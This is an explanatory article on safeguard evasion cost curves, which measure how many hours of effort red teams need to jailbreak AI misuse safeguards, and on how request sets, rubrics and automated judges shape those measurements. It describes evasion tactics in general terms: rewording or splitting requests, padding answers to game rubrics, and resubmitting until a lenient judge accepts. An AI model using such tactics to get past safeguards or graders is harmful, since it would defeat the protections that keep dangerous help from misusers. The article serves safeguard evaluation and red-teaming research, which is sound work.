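# Safeguard evasion cost curves: measuring the effort needed to get past AI misuse safeguards

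## What is a safeguard evasion cost curve?

A safeguard evasion cost curve is a graph of how many harmful requests an attacker can get an AI system to fulfil as the attacker puts more effort into getting past its safeguards. The horizontal axis shows effort, usually in hours, and the vertical axis shows the number of requests fulfilled from a list that the testers fixed before they started. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the curve as part of a longer argument about whether a developer can safely release an AI assistant.

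Developers need such measurements because AI models have become useful for harmful work as well as ordinary work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives one example. Non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory protocols for recovering viruses had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet. A developer who offers such a model to the public has to keep that help from people who would misuse it and find out how well the protection works.

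### The safeguards

A misuse safeguard is a measure that keeps users from getting harmful help from an AI system. Developers usually combine several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection. Clymer and colleagues list more safeguards for a hypothetical developer.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate models. An input classifier reads each request and can block it before the assistant sees it, while an output classifier reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer. In the hypothetical developer's system, both classifiers also log what they block. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account, and a human reviewer may report the worst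 cases to the authorities. A ban achieves little if the user can quickly open a new account, so the developer also checks identities, a practice known as "know your customer" (KYC). Finally, the developer patches the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours, adding to the training data evasion methods that the output classifier catches, that people post online, or that outsiders report for a cash reward.

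The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as bans and identity checks, stop people who would misuse the system from accessing it. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching, keep the others effective over time. These safeguards set an attacker back in different ways. After a refusal or a blocked answer, the attacker has to try again, while a ban means losing an account. A patch can stop a whole method from working, so the attacker has to find a new one.

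### Jailbreaks, red teams and success rates

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak can be reused for most or all harmful requests with little further thought from the attacker. Studies differ on how large a share of those requests a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal.

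Developers and outside testers use red teams to find these weaknesses before other people do. A red team is a group of people who attack the system so that its owner can measure the weaknesses and repair them. Testers have usually reported the result as an attack success rate, the share of requests that the attacker gets fulfilled within a fixed number of attempts.

That rate is easy to compute, but it doesn't show how many attempts a success took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. If ten attempts are allowed, attacks on both models have a success rate of 100%, although the second model took ten times as many attempts. Refusal rates also leave out the effort needed. OpenAI reports that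 its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those tests, but it doesn't show how much longer Astra would hold out against a person who kept changing the attack.

### Reading the curve

The curve keeps information that a single rate leaves out. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, experts on the danger in question first write the request set, a list of harmful requests used to measure every attacker's progress. Each red team member then tries to get those requests fulfilled, in any order and with any input, while the developer records the time they spend on evasion. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model gives with its safeguards removed. This produces one curve for each red team member, and the developer combines these into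 a smooth trend.

A single attacker's curve never falls, because fulfilled requests stay in the count. A long flat stretch means the attacker is searching without success. A sudden steep rise usually means the attacker has found something reusable. Strong safeguards keep the curve close to the horizontal axis for a long time.

One can read the graph in two directions. Starting from the horizontal axis, a reader picks an amount of effort and finds the number of requests fulfilled by then. Divided by the size of the request set, this is an attack success rate with the budget stated in hours, so a conventional success rate amounts to one point on the curve. Starting from the vertical axis, a reader picks a number of requests, r, and finds the effort it took to get that many. Clymer and colleagues write this inverse reading as E(r). If N(t) stands for the number of requests that one attacker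 has got fulfilled after t hours, then

E(r) = the smallest t for which N(t) ≥ r.

E(r) covers only the time spent on evasion. Even a person with an unsafeguarded model needs time to think of questions and read the answers, and Clymer and colleagues account for that time separately. They also treat E(r) as a random variable, because attackers differ. One member of a red team may need an hour for the first two requests and another may need nine, so E(2) is a probability distribution over times.

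Sometimes the test ends too early to give an exact value. If a red team member stops after 12 hours with seven requests fulfilled, then E(8) for that person is more than 12 hours by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such a result censored, and reports should present it as a lower bound on the effort needed.

### Two systems and ten requests

An invented example shows why the whole curve is worth drawing. An attacker has a set of ten requests and 12 hours to spend on each of two systems. On system A, the attacker gets no requests through for two hours, then finds a single attack that works on all ten and gets them through in the next half hour. On system B, no attack works on more than one request, so the attacker has to start over each time and gets one request through every hour.

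| Hours spent on evasion | Requests fulfilled on A | Requests fulfilled on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 |

A tester who reports only the success rate after 12 hours will write 100% for both systems and conclude that they are equally weak. After two hours, the rates are 0% for A and 20% for B, so B looks weaker. After three hours, they are 100% and 30%, so A looks much weaker. The curves cross a few minutes after the two-hour mark.

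The same reversal appears when the curve is read inversely, as the hours E(r) needed to get r answers. Suppose that system A's ten answers arrive one every three minutes. Then E(r) is 2 + 0.05r on A and r on B. Two answers take 2.1 hours on A and 2 hours on B, while three take 2.15 hours on A and 3 hours on B. B is therefore the faster target only for an attacker who needs one or two answers.

The obvious summary figures rank A and B differently. A looks stronger by the time to the first fulfilled request, which is about two hours on A and one hour on B. B looks stronger by the time to half the list, which is 2.25 hours on A and five on B, and by the average time per request over the whole list, which is 15 minutes on A and an hour on B. Choosing among these figures means assuming how many answers an attacker needs, which depends on the kind of harm. The ranking is straightforward only when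 one curve lies below the other at every level of effort, and even then it holds only for that request set and those attackers.

### Older forms of the idea

Computer security had a term for the effort needed to break in, "work factor", long before AI assistants existed. Saltzer and Schroeder took it from analysts of physical security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle is to compare the effort needed to get around a protection with the resources of a likely attacker. In their example, a four-letter password has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough against an attacker who has to type each one at a terminal, but not against one whose computer tries a million passwords a second and gets through them all in under half a second.

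Research on passwords later turned this single cost into a curve. Bonneau, in *The science of guessing* (2012), worked with Yahoo to collect the passwords of almost 70 million users in scrambled form, which kept the frequencies and hid the passwords themselves. Bonneau then asked how an attacker would fare who tries the most popular password on every account, then the second most popular, and so on. Let p₁ be the share of accounts with the most popular password, p₂ the share with the next, and so on down the list. Two measures follow:

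- The success rate after β guesses per account is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β.
- The work factor for a share α of the accounts is the smallest number of guesses j for which p₁ + p₂ + … + p_j ≥ α.

These correspond to the two readings of a safeguard evasion cost curve, with guesses in place of hours and accounts in place of requests. The most popular password alone opened 1.08% of the Yahoo accounts. Bonneau gives the effort needed to open larger shares in bits, the length of a random key that would be equally hard to guess. Converted back into guesses per account, the estimates are roughly 55,000 for a quarter of the accounts, 2 million for half and 100 million for three quarters.

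Bonneau plotted the effort required at every value of α, because each value describes a different kind of attack, and called the result a guessing curve. There is also a mathematical reason to plot every value: for any two success rates, one can construct a set of passwords where reaching the higher rate takes more effort than reaching the lower one by any chosen factor. Knowing the effort needed to break into the first quarter of the accounts therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the effort needed for half.

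An important difference from passwords is that nobody has a list of all possible jailbreaks ranked by how likely they are to work. Bonneau assumed an attacker who knows how common each password is and guesses in the best possible order, so the guessing curve depends only on the passwords. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that many protections can be defeated only by indirect strategies, such as searching for a mistake in the implementation, and that it is very hard to estimate how long such a search will take. A safeguard evasion cost curve records searches that particular people carried out, and better attackers might have needed less time.

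Password research shows how large that effect can be. Before Bonneau's work, researchers measured password strength mostly by running cracking software. Bonneau cites two studies of the same MySpace passwords, done three years apart. The later team did about a hundred times better just by choosing a better list of words to try. Similarly, a weak red team can make weak safeguards look hard to evade.

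### Why effort matters when safeguards can fail

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would not have distinguished between them. But the effort required varied. For two systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes on one and more than seven hours on the other to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse.

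Effort is also the natural unit when an attack fails. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that its automated attacks found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models tested. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. This estimate is a censored result in dollars, and FAR.AI does not call the two models secure.

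The practical question is who has the skill, time and money to break a given system. Clymer and colleagues base their argument on a novice who works alone, has little experience in the relevant field and has less than $30,000 to spend. A search that takes an expert seven hours may take such a novice far longer, as the UK AI Security Institute expects, and some novices will give up. Seven hours would hardly delay a skilled, well-funded team. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a defender should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers can spend, and need not aim for perfect robustness.

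The weak point in this reasoning is that one person can do the work of finding a way past a safeguard and everyone else can copy it. The institute's expert, for example, succeeded in 10 minutes by finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public. Clymer and colleagues try to account for copying by letting the red team search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets where a novice could do so, and by continuing the tests for as long as the assistant is available.

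## How are the requests chosen, and how does the choice shape the curve?

A safeguard evasion cost curve counts requests from a fixed list, so it depends on the list as well as on the safeguards. If attackers could choose their own requests as they went, they could count any answer that looked forbidden, even one that would help nobody do harm. Ten successes for one attacker would then not mean the same as ten for another. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, recommend that red teams work towards specific goals and know in advance what would count as a breach.

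A fixed list also lets researchers repeat a test. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, gave several models 398 high-risk biology requests in May 2026 and again in July, without any jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of them the first time and 73.5% the second, while GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. The requests and the grading were the same both times, so the differences almost certainly come from changes in the safeguards.

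A fixed list of requests still leaves their wording open. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, each request stands for a piece of information to obtain. Red team members may paraphrase the request, split it into parts or ask for something that sounds innocent, and they can assemble their answer from several conversations.

### From a path to harm to a list

The UK AI Security Institute advises developers to start by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Clymer and colleagues have experts narrow a broad category of harm, such as offensive hacking, to a particular path, such as writing a computer virus. Tests of what the model can do without safeguards help the experts decide which paths are plausible. The experts write requests for each stage of the path, and the share of requests at each stage should match what a real attacker would ask. Uplift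 studies, which compare people who have an AI model's help with people who don't, can help estimate those shares. Even so, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example has only expert judgement as evidence that the requests are representative.

FAR.AI built a much larger set, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It has 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests in each domain are technical with no stated intent, and the other half are less technical but have a plainly harmful purpose.

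For the technical half, the team divided each domain into six subdomains and wrote a short description and two example requests for each. A jailbroken language model produced 15 candidates per subdomain, 450 in all, and then revised them in up to three rounds to remove filler, statements of intent and any suggestion of a legitimate use. Three other models rated the candidates, and the team reviewed those on which the models disagreed and chose six per subdomain. Two outside experts then independently rated each of these 180 requests on whether it made technical sense, whether the answer would do harm beyond the ordinary risks of knowledge with both good and bad uses, and whether someone could make it sound harmless without changing what it asked for. The team used the experts' suggestions to revise requests that fell short.

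FAR.AI used the last criterion to exclude requests that are harmful only because of a stated purpose. A user who asks where to buy an ordinary product and gives a violent reason, for example, can delete the reason and get the same answer. The team also avoided concentrating on the most extreme requests, because safeguards may detect those more easily and attackers want help with many other things.

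The experts largely agreed about biology, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same materials and procedures often have industrial or educational uses. Timm and colleagues therefore sent each request ten times to each of four models with no jailbreak. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only two of the 180 technical requests between them, Grok 4.5 answered 15, and no model answered any of the requests with an obvious harmful purpose. The team also asked each model to classify every request as harmful or harmless, and only one of the 1,440 verdicts was "harmless". But a refusal to classify counted as a verdict of "harmful", which weakens this last result because an overcautious filter would have produced the same figures.

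Running the requests without jailbreaks also shows where a curve starts. Grok 4.5 answered seven of the 72 radiological and nuclear requests when the testers just repeated the question. An attacker would get those seven answers with almost no effort, so the curve would start near seven instead of zero.

The requests with a plain purpose got less scrutiny. FAR.AI took most of the material for three domains from an existing dataset, had a model write similar requests for the other two, and removed duplicates and requests that made no technical sense. Outside experts did not rate them. Marshall and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had fifteen experts with doctorates write every BioTIER request by hand. Each request had to pass three rounds of review, and the reviewers had to agree on it. The team then looked for themes, types of biological agent and kinds of request that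 the set had missed, partly by having language models rate every request for qualities such as detail and practicality. The experts wrote more requests to fill the gaps. BioTIER also has 144 requests that a model should answer. These don't belong on an evasion cost curve, but they show whether a model refuses harmful requests by blocking ordinary biology as well.

### Size and difficulty

Anthropic has tested its safeguards by giving red team members short lists of requests, with ten in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and eight in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A curve for eight requests can rise only in steps of 12.5% of the set, compared with 1.4% for 72 requests.

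A short list is also a small sample of what an attacker might ask. Suppose testers pick eight questions at random from a domain. A jailbreak that works on half of all the questions in that domain has a 14% chance of working on at least six of the eight, while one that works on three quarters has only a 68% chance. The test would often fail to distinguish the two jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues calculate how many requests it takes to be confident that a jailbreak clears a given bar. Let τ be the bar, as a share of requests, and let δ be the margin by which a good jailbreak exceeds it. The number of requests needed is

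n = [(z_α √(τ(1 − τ)) + z_β √((τ + δ)(1 − τ − δ))) / δ]², rounded up.

The two z values set the acceptable risk of error. FAR.AI uses z_α = 1.645, so a jailbreak exactly at the bar has a 5% chance of passing, and z_β = 0.842, so a jailbreak that beats the bar by the full margin has an 80% chance. For a bar of 75% and a margin of ten percentage points, n is 103 requests. Halving the margin to five points raises n to 441. FAR.AI's set has 72 requests per domain, fewer than either calculation requires.

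Large request sets are expensive to run, so FAR.AI tested its 1,500 candidate jailbreaks in stages. It tried each one on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least four went on to 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 went on to the full 72. The first test is small, but it rejects few effective jailbreaks because its pass mark is low. A candidate that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

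The difficulty of the requests can matter as much as their number. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, red team members submitted reports of their best jailbreaks. Only four reports had a good answer to the hardest of the ten requests, while more than 30 had one to the easiest. Ten requests like the easiest one would have produced a much steeper curve against the same safeguards. Sharma and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing questions that malicious users would need answered, but these can still differ in difficulty. Publishing results for each request lets readers see how much the total depends on a few of them.

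### Order

If red team members can choose the order of requests, as in Clymer and colleagues' procedure, they can search for the easiest ones first, which raises the early part of the curve.

In an invented example, four requests need 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours of separate work. An attacker carrying out the harmful project would need the answers in a different order, with successive requests taking 1, 3, 2 and 6 hours. The table gives the total hours spent by the time the attacker has each number of answers.

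| Requests fulfilled | Easiest first | Order of the project | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The whole set takes 12 hours in any order, but the order affects how soon the attacker gets answers. An attacker who follows the project's order has three answers after six hours, while one who uses a random order needs nine hours on average to get three. In this example, a test with a random order would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. If the project began with the six-hour request, a random order could make them look weaker. The example also assumes that every request needs its own attack. If one jailbreak works on every request, finding it takes nearly all the time and the order hardly matters.

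Clymer and colleagues prefer the free order because it is cautious. Real attackers have less choice than the red team because they have to ask for what they need next. For a more realistic figure, a developer can sort the requests into the activities that make up a project and hand them out in that sequence, with some red team members starting partway through so that the later stages also get tested. This takes more work from threat experts. A compromise is to leave the order free but score attackers by the number of requests fulfilled in their weakest category. An attacker with nine answers about one stage and none about another would then score zero instead of nine. The stricter score suits harms that require every stage to succeed, provided the attacker can't get the missing information elsewhere.

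### How high is "universal"?

Researchers disagree about how high a curve has to jump before the jailbreak that caused the jump counts as universal. Some definitions set no numerical threshold. For example, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes universal jailbreaks as working across "a wide variety of harmful queries".

| Source | What a universal jailbreak must unlock |
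|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Any question, with the same answer as unrestricted access would give |
| Sharma and colleagues | The "vast majority" of questions in a domain |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A majority of the target questions in a domain |
| Timm and colleagues | At least 75% of the requests in at least one domain |
| AI Frontiers | A wide variety of harmful questions |

Cunningham and colleagues attribute their definition to Sharma and colleagues, although their "a majority" is a lower threshold than Sharma's "the vast majority". In their results they use two higher thresholds. They call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it works on at least six of the eight requests, and they report separately whether any attack worked on all eight. The choice of threshold changes the result considerably. Against an older version of Anthropic's classifiers, red team members found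 13 attacks that worked on at least six requests, but only four of these worked on all eight.

Six out of eight is 75%, the same proportion that FAR.AI requires, but FAR.AI's jailbreaks have to work on 54 of the 72 requests in a domain, which is much harder to do by luck. They also have to work on both kinds of request. A domain has 36 of each, so a jailbreak that works on all 36 of one kind still needs 18 of the other. But FAR.AI's requirement is lenient in that one domain is enough. A jailbreak that works on 54 chemistry requests and nothing else counts as universal, although 54 is only 15% of the full set of 360. Many of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found by random search worked in a single domain.

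An attacker's curve can also rise higher than any one jailbreak would take it, because the curve counts successes from every method the attacker tried. Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as those of an unsafeguarded model, and no single report contained such answers to more than five of the ten requests. The most successful red team member reached six by combining reports.

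Sharma and colleagues justify their high bar by arguing that non-experts would need help with most steps of a complex scientific process and could not check the answers themselves. That reasoning does not apply to a harm that needs only one or two answers.

### Routes to harm that the list misses

Coverage is hardest when there are many ways to cause the same kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that should be unusually easy to get answered, such as malware tasks that closely resemble legitimate programming. If attackers can't get help even with these, they probably can't get help with the rest. The developer would have to support that inference with experiments or expert judgement.

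FAR.AI made nearly the opposite choice. It excluded requests with harmless rewordings because answers are easier to grade when the request is clearly harmful. But attackers do reword requests. Sharma and colleagues found that rewording was one of the two main tactics in their most serious reports, though they thought many of the resulting answers were less useful than their scores suggested. FAR.AI's results therefore apply best to requests that have no harmless rewording, and may overstate the effort an attacker needs for a project that also depends on knowledge with ordinary uses.

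BioTIER shows how leaving out one topic can make safeguards look stronger than they are. In the four models that refused the most high-risk requests, all from Anthropic's Claude family, the same theme accounted for 42–45% of the requests wrongly answered. Marshall and colleagues keep the theme anonymous for safety. Most of the 52 models in the study answered every request in it. If the test had omitted this theme, the four best models would have had little more than half as many failures, and readers would not have known about the weakness. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results separately for each category of biological risk, which would make such weaknesses easier to see.

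Some requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, because even the question can point an attacker towards a method. Testers then use milder substitutes, as Sharma and colleagues did for all ten of their requests. A substitute is useful only if the safeguards respond to it as they would to the original request. The curve will understate the effort needed for evasion if the safeguards block the substitutes less reliably, and overstate it if the developer trained the safeguards mainly on the substitutes. Clymer and colleagues say the developer has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that the safeguards' training covered the substitutes and the original path to harm equally thoroughly.

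### Reuse, tuning and ownership

A request set becomes less useful as it is reused, because red team members may remember the answers. The answers to mild substitutes may also be on the internet already. Someone who knows the right answer can tell when the model has given a wrong one and keep trying, which a novice could not do.

Clymer and colleagues discuss several ways to handle this. The most realistic is to keep the answers secret and penalise wrong submissions heavily, since a real attacker would lose time by acting on false information. This works only while the red team doesn't know the answers. The developer in their example keeps the answers secret but allows a submission every five minutes without penalty. A developer could also tell everyone the answers at the start, so that nobody gains from having seen a request before. This would make the test easier for the attackers, so the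 measured effort would be a cautious estimate. Whoever runs the test would have to watch for attackers who paste the answer into their prompt and have the model repeat it.

Another remedy is to write new requests, but this makes results harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight requests before testing newer versions of their safeguards, and gave the old requests and marking guides to the red team to help improve its submissions. They then reported that two systems, one tested with the old set and one with the new, had almost the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. If requests vary in difficulty as widely as they did in Sharma and colleagues' test, which they can, replacing four could easily hide a real difference between the systems or create a false one. Comparing the systems on only the four shared requests would be fairer, though very coarse.

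Safeguards can also be fitted too closely to a set of test requests. A developer who trains a classifier on those requests, or on very similar ones, will push the curve down without making it harder to get answers to other harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues propose hiding both the requests and the process for writing them from the team that builds the safeguards. SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, forbids them to train on its evaluations and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't identify tasks to work on. It also puts canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaks easier to detect, into its test files. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' results on these and on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen has probably benefited from exposure to them.

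This secrecy conflicts with calls for shared benchmarks. GovAI argues that they are needed because there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, but developers could tune their safeguards to any set of requests they can all use. SecureBio's combination of shared and private tasks seems the best available answer, although it requires outsiders to trust the organisation that holds the private tasks.

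Outsiders have to trust the developer when it owns the set of requests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's policy, under which the company may deploy a system if the system answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions from an internal benchmark. xAI built that benchmark with SecureBio's help. On BioTIER's high-risk requests, xAI's Grok 4.20 answered about a fifth in May 2026 and about a third in July. This doesn't prove that the model failed xAI's own test, because the two sets may be based on different definitions of "restricted". Outsiders can't tell whether it failed without seeing the internal questions. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence about safeguards or assess what the developer has gathered. That work naturally includes the choice of requests.

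An outside author still has to decide which requests belong on the list, and developers differ on which requests to refuse. Wang and colleagues argue that no single definition of harmful behaviour fits every product. Marshall and colleagues consider 149 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk requests suitable for verified researchers, so the same answer could be a safeguard failure on a public chatbot and normal service in a vetted laboratory. If a developer deliberately allows a request, an attacker who gets it answered hasn't evaded a safeguard. Counting that answer as an evasion would raise the curve because the list's author and the developer disagree about policy.

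## When does a request count as fulfilled?

Testers with a fixed list of requests still need to decide which answers are good enough to count. A model may refuse, give a vague outline, answer a related question, or answer as fully as it would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues score these outcomes from 0 to 1 by comparing each answer with the one the model gives without safeguards. This separates the strength of the safeguards from the ability of the model, because a poor answer isn't credited to the safeguards if the model couldn't have answered well without them.

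The curve counts whole requests, so testers also need a bar, the lowest score at which a request counts as fulfilled. If sᵢ(t) is an attacker's best score on request i after t hours and θ is the bar, then

N(t) = the number of requests i for which sᵢ(t) ≥ θ.

Raising θ can only lower the curve or leave it unchanged, and the drop can be large. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, no report had acceptable answers to more than five of the ten questions when answers had to be about as detailed as an unsafeguarded model's, but nine had acceptable answers to more than six when half that detail was enough.

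### How a rubric works

Anthropic and FAR.AI both grade answers with a method that Sharma and colleagues developed. They put each question to a model without safeguards and collect five answers. A language model lists the key facts in each answer, grouped by topic, and leaves out general knowledge and anything already in the question. A typical answer yields 8 to 18 topics. The language model then merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping mainly the facts that most of the answers share. To grade an attacker's answer, a language model gives one point for each topic on which the answer contains at least one of the rubric's facts.

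Even unsafeguarded answers rarely get full marks. Most cover about two-thirds of the topics, so Sharma and colleagues count their average score as fully helpful. On a rubric with 12 topics, that average would be about 8, so an attacker's answer would need only 4 points, a third of the rubric, to count as having "half the detail".

The points show that a fact is present, but not that the whole answer is correct or usable. Some red team members took advantage of this by getting the model to write very long answers, which earned points through sheer volume. A rubric can also be too harsh, because a good answer will lose points if it uses a method missing from the five samples.

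### Where testers set the bar

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it got at least half the rubric score of a model without safeguards. In later tests they also defined a "strong pass" at 75% and raised the attacker's reward by 5% for each one. The bonus matters because attackers work towards the threshold that earns them money. Sharma and colleagues had paid for answers that reached half detail and told participants only which answers had done so. Participants had little reason to improve an answer beyond that, so the results at the stricter threshold probably understate what they could have achieved.

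FAR.AI tests other companies' models through their public interfaces and has no unsafeguarded versions to compare them with. Timm and colleagues instead built each rubric from ten answers by a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after discarding any that didn't comply well enough. They classified each topic as harmful or harmless and gave credit only for the harmful ones, so that a safe partial answer would not count as a success.

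Three automated judges, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, then score every answer from 0 to 1, and an answer must pass all three. The first rates how fully the answer complies and the second how relevant it is to the original request, each with a passing score of 0.75. The third rates how much of the rubric's harmful content the answer contains, with a passing score of 0.5 because the rubrics list more than any one answer needs.

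On a rubric with 12 harmful topics, an answer would need to cover 6 under FAR.AI's rule, and 4 under Anthropic's if the average unsafeguarded answer scores 8. FAR.AI's bar therefore looks stricter, though confirming this would require grading the same answers under both rules. FAR.AI's score also measures something slightly different. A model with much more knowledge than DeepSeek could meet the bar even if its answer left out much of what it could provide, while a model with less knowledge could miss the bar even with its fullest answer.

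### What attackers know when they submit an answer

The submission rules that Clymer and colleagues discuss as a remedy for reused requests also change the effort on the horizontal axis.

Suppose an attacker gets a new answer from the model every half hour. The first three contain mistakes a novice would not notice, and the fourth is correct.

- **Answer unknown, with penalties:** If each wrong submission adds four hours, the attacker who submits every candidate gets credit after 14 hours.
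- **Answer unknown, without penalties:** The attacker submits each candidate as it comes and gets credit after two hours.
- **Answer known:** The attacker sees at once what is wrong with the first candidate, asks for a correction, and may finish within an hour.

The safeguards are the same in all three cases. The penalty accounts for 12 of the 14 hours, so a tester who imposes a penalty needs good evidence for its size. Real attackers facing a penalty would also spend time checking their answers before submitting them.

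In Clymer and colleagues' main example, which has no penalties, the attacker sees the score after each submission and can change the answer to see whether the score rises. A novice has no such feedback, so the measured curve should rise earlier than a novice's would. Sharma and colleagues gave less feedback. For most of their programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

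### How often automated judges are wrong

Timm and colleagues checked their judges against human labels on 600 answers. Four hundred came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split about evenly between answers the judges had accepted and answers they had rejected. The other 200 were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Five members of FAR.AI's red team, who were not experts in the subjects, decided whether each answer gave specific, usable help with the original request. A second person labelled a fifth of the answers, and the two sets of labels mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80.

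The judges disagreed with the first labels on 84 answers. Reviewers relabelled those answers without seeing the earlier verdicts, and sided with the judges on 18. Under the corrected labels, the judges had accepted 8 of 354 failed answers, a false positive rate of 2.3% (2.9% before the review), and rejected 58 of 246 successful ones, a false negative rate of 23.6% (28.5% before). The reviewers checked only disagreements, so the review could only lower the measured error and would have missed any mistake that the judges and the first labeller shared.

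Missing almost a quarter of successes has a large effect on a test with a 75% bar. Let p be the share of requests on which an attack truly succeeds and q the share on which the judges say it does. On average,

q = p × (1 − 0.236) + (1 − p) × 0.023.

An attack that truly succeeds on 90% of requests would score about 69%. In one of FAR.AI's domains, which has 72 requests, it would get about 65 good answers but credit for only about 50, short of the 54, or 75%, it needs to count as universal. To score 75%, an attack would have to truly succeed on about 98% of requests, or 71 of the 72. An attack that truly succeeded on 75% would score only about 58%.

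This calculation assumes that the average error rates apply to every request and every attack. They clearly differ between domains. Applying the same formula to each domain's own error rates gives these results:

| Domain | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | True success rate needed to score 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 11.4% | 0% | 85% |
| Chemical | 19.0% | 7.6% | 92% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 22.9% | 2.2% | 97% |
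| Explosives | 26.9% | 1.2% | Out of reach: a perfect attack averages 73% |
| Biological | 33.3% | 0% | Out of reach: a perfect attack averages 67% |

Each row rests on only 42 to 60 successful answers, so the figures are rough. For biology, the 95% confidence interval for the share of successes rejected is 23% to 46%. The biology row still matters because FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models on its July leaderboard, and strict judging may explain part of that result. It can't explain all of it, since ten biology jailbreaks built by an expert met the threshold on Grok 4.3. Either luck helped those jailbreaks or the judges miss fewer successes with some attacks than with others.

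The share of successes that the judges miss also depends on the mix of accepted and rejected answers in the sample. Of the 206 Grok and Gemini answers that the judges rejected, 58 were successes. In a full test where rejected answers far outnumber accepted ones, the judges could miss more than 23.6% of all successes.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change how the models compare. The judges missed similar shares of successes on Gemini (24.7%) and Grok (23.0%), which supports the argument for those two. The reviewers confirmed no successful answers from Claude or GPT among the 200, so the share missed can't be calculated for them, but missed successes can't have been common in that sample.

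When a human attacker can resubmit, a good answer that the judge rejects may pass on a later try, so a false negative often just delays the rise in the attacker's curve. A false positive raises the curve permanently, and the chance of one grows with each submission. If a judge accepts 2.3% of worthless answers, independently each time, an attacker who submits 30 of them has a 50% chance of getting at least one accepted. At one submission every five minutes, that takes about two and a half hours.

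### Which automated judges agree best with people?

Researchers have built many judges, and the choice of judge affects the measured success rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six of them on two sets of human-labelled answers. The first set has 400 answers from four older models. The second has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and leaves out refusals, which are the easiest to grade. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would come from the grading method.

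JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongReject, which screens out refusals and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. HarmBench, a classifier trained for this task, was third.

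JailbreakBench, which uses a language model to give a single overall verdict, did worse. It agreed with people on 85.5% of the second set, but only 73 of those 330 answers were successes, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right 78% of the time. More than a third of the answers that JailbreakBench counted as fulfilling the request were failures.

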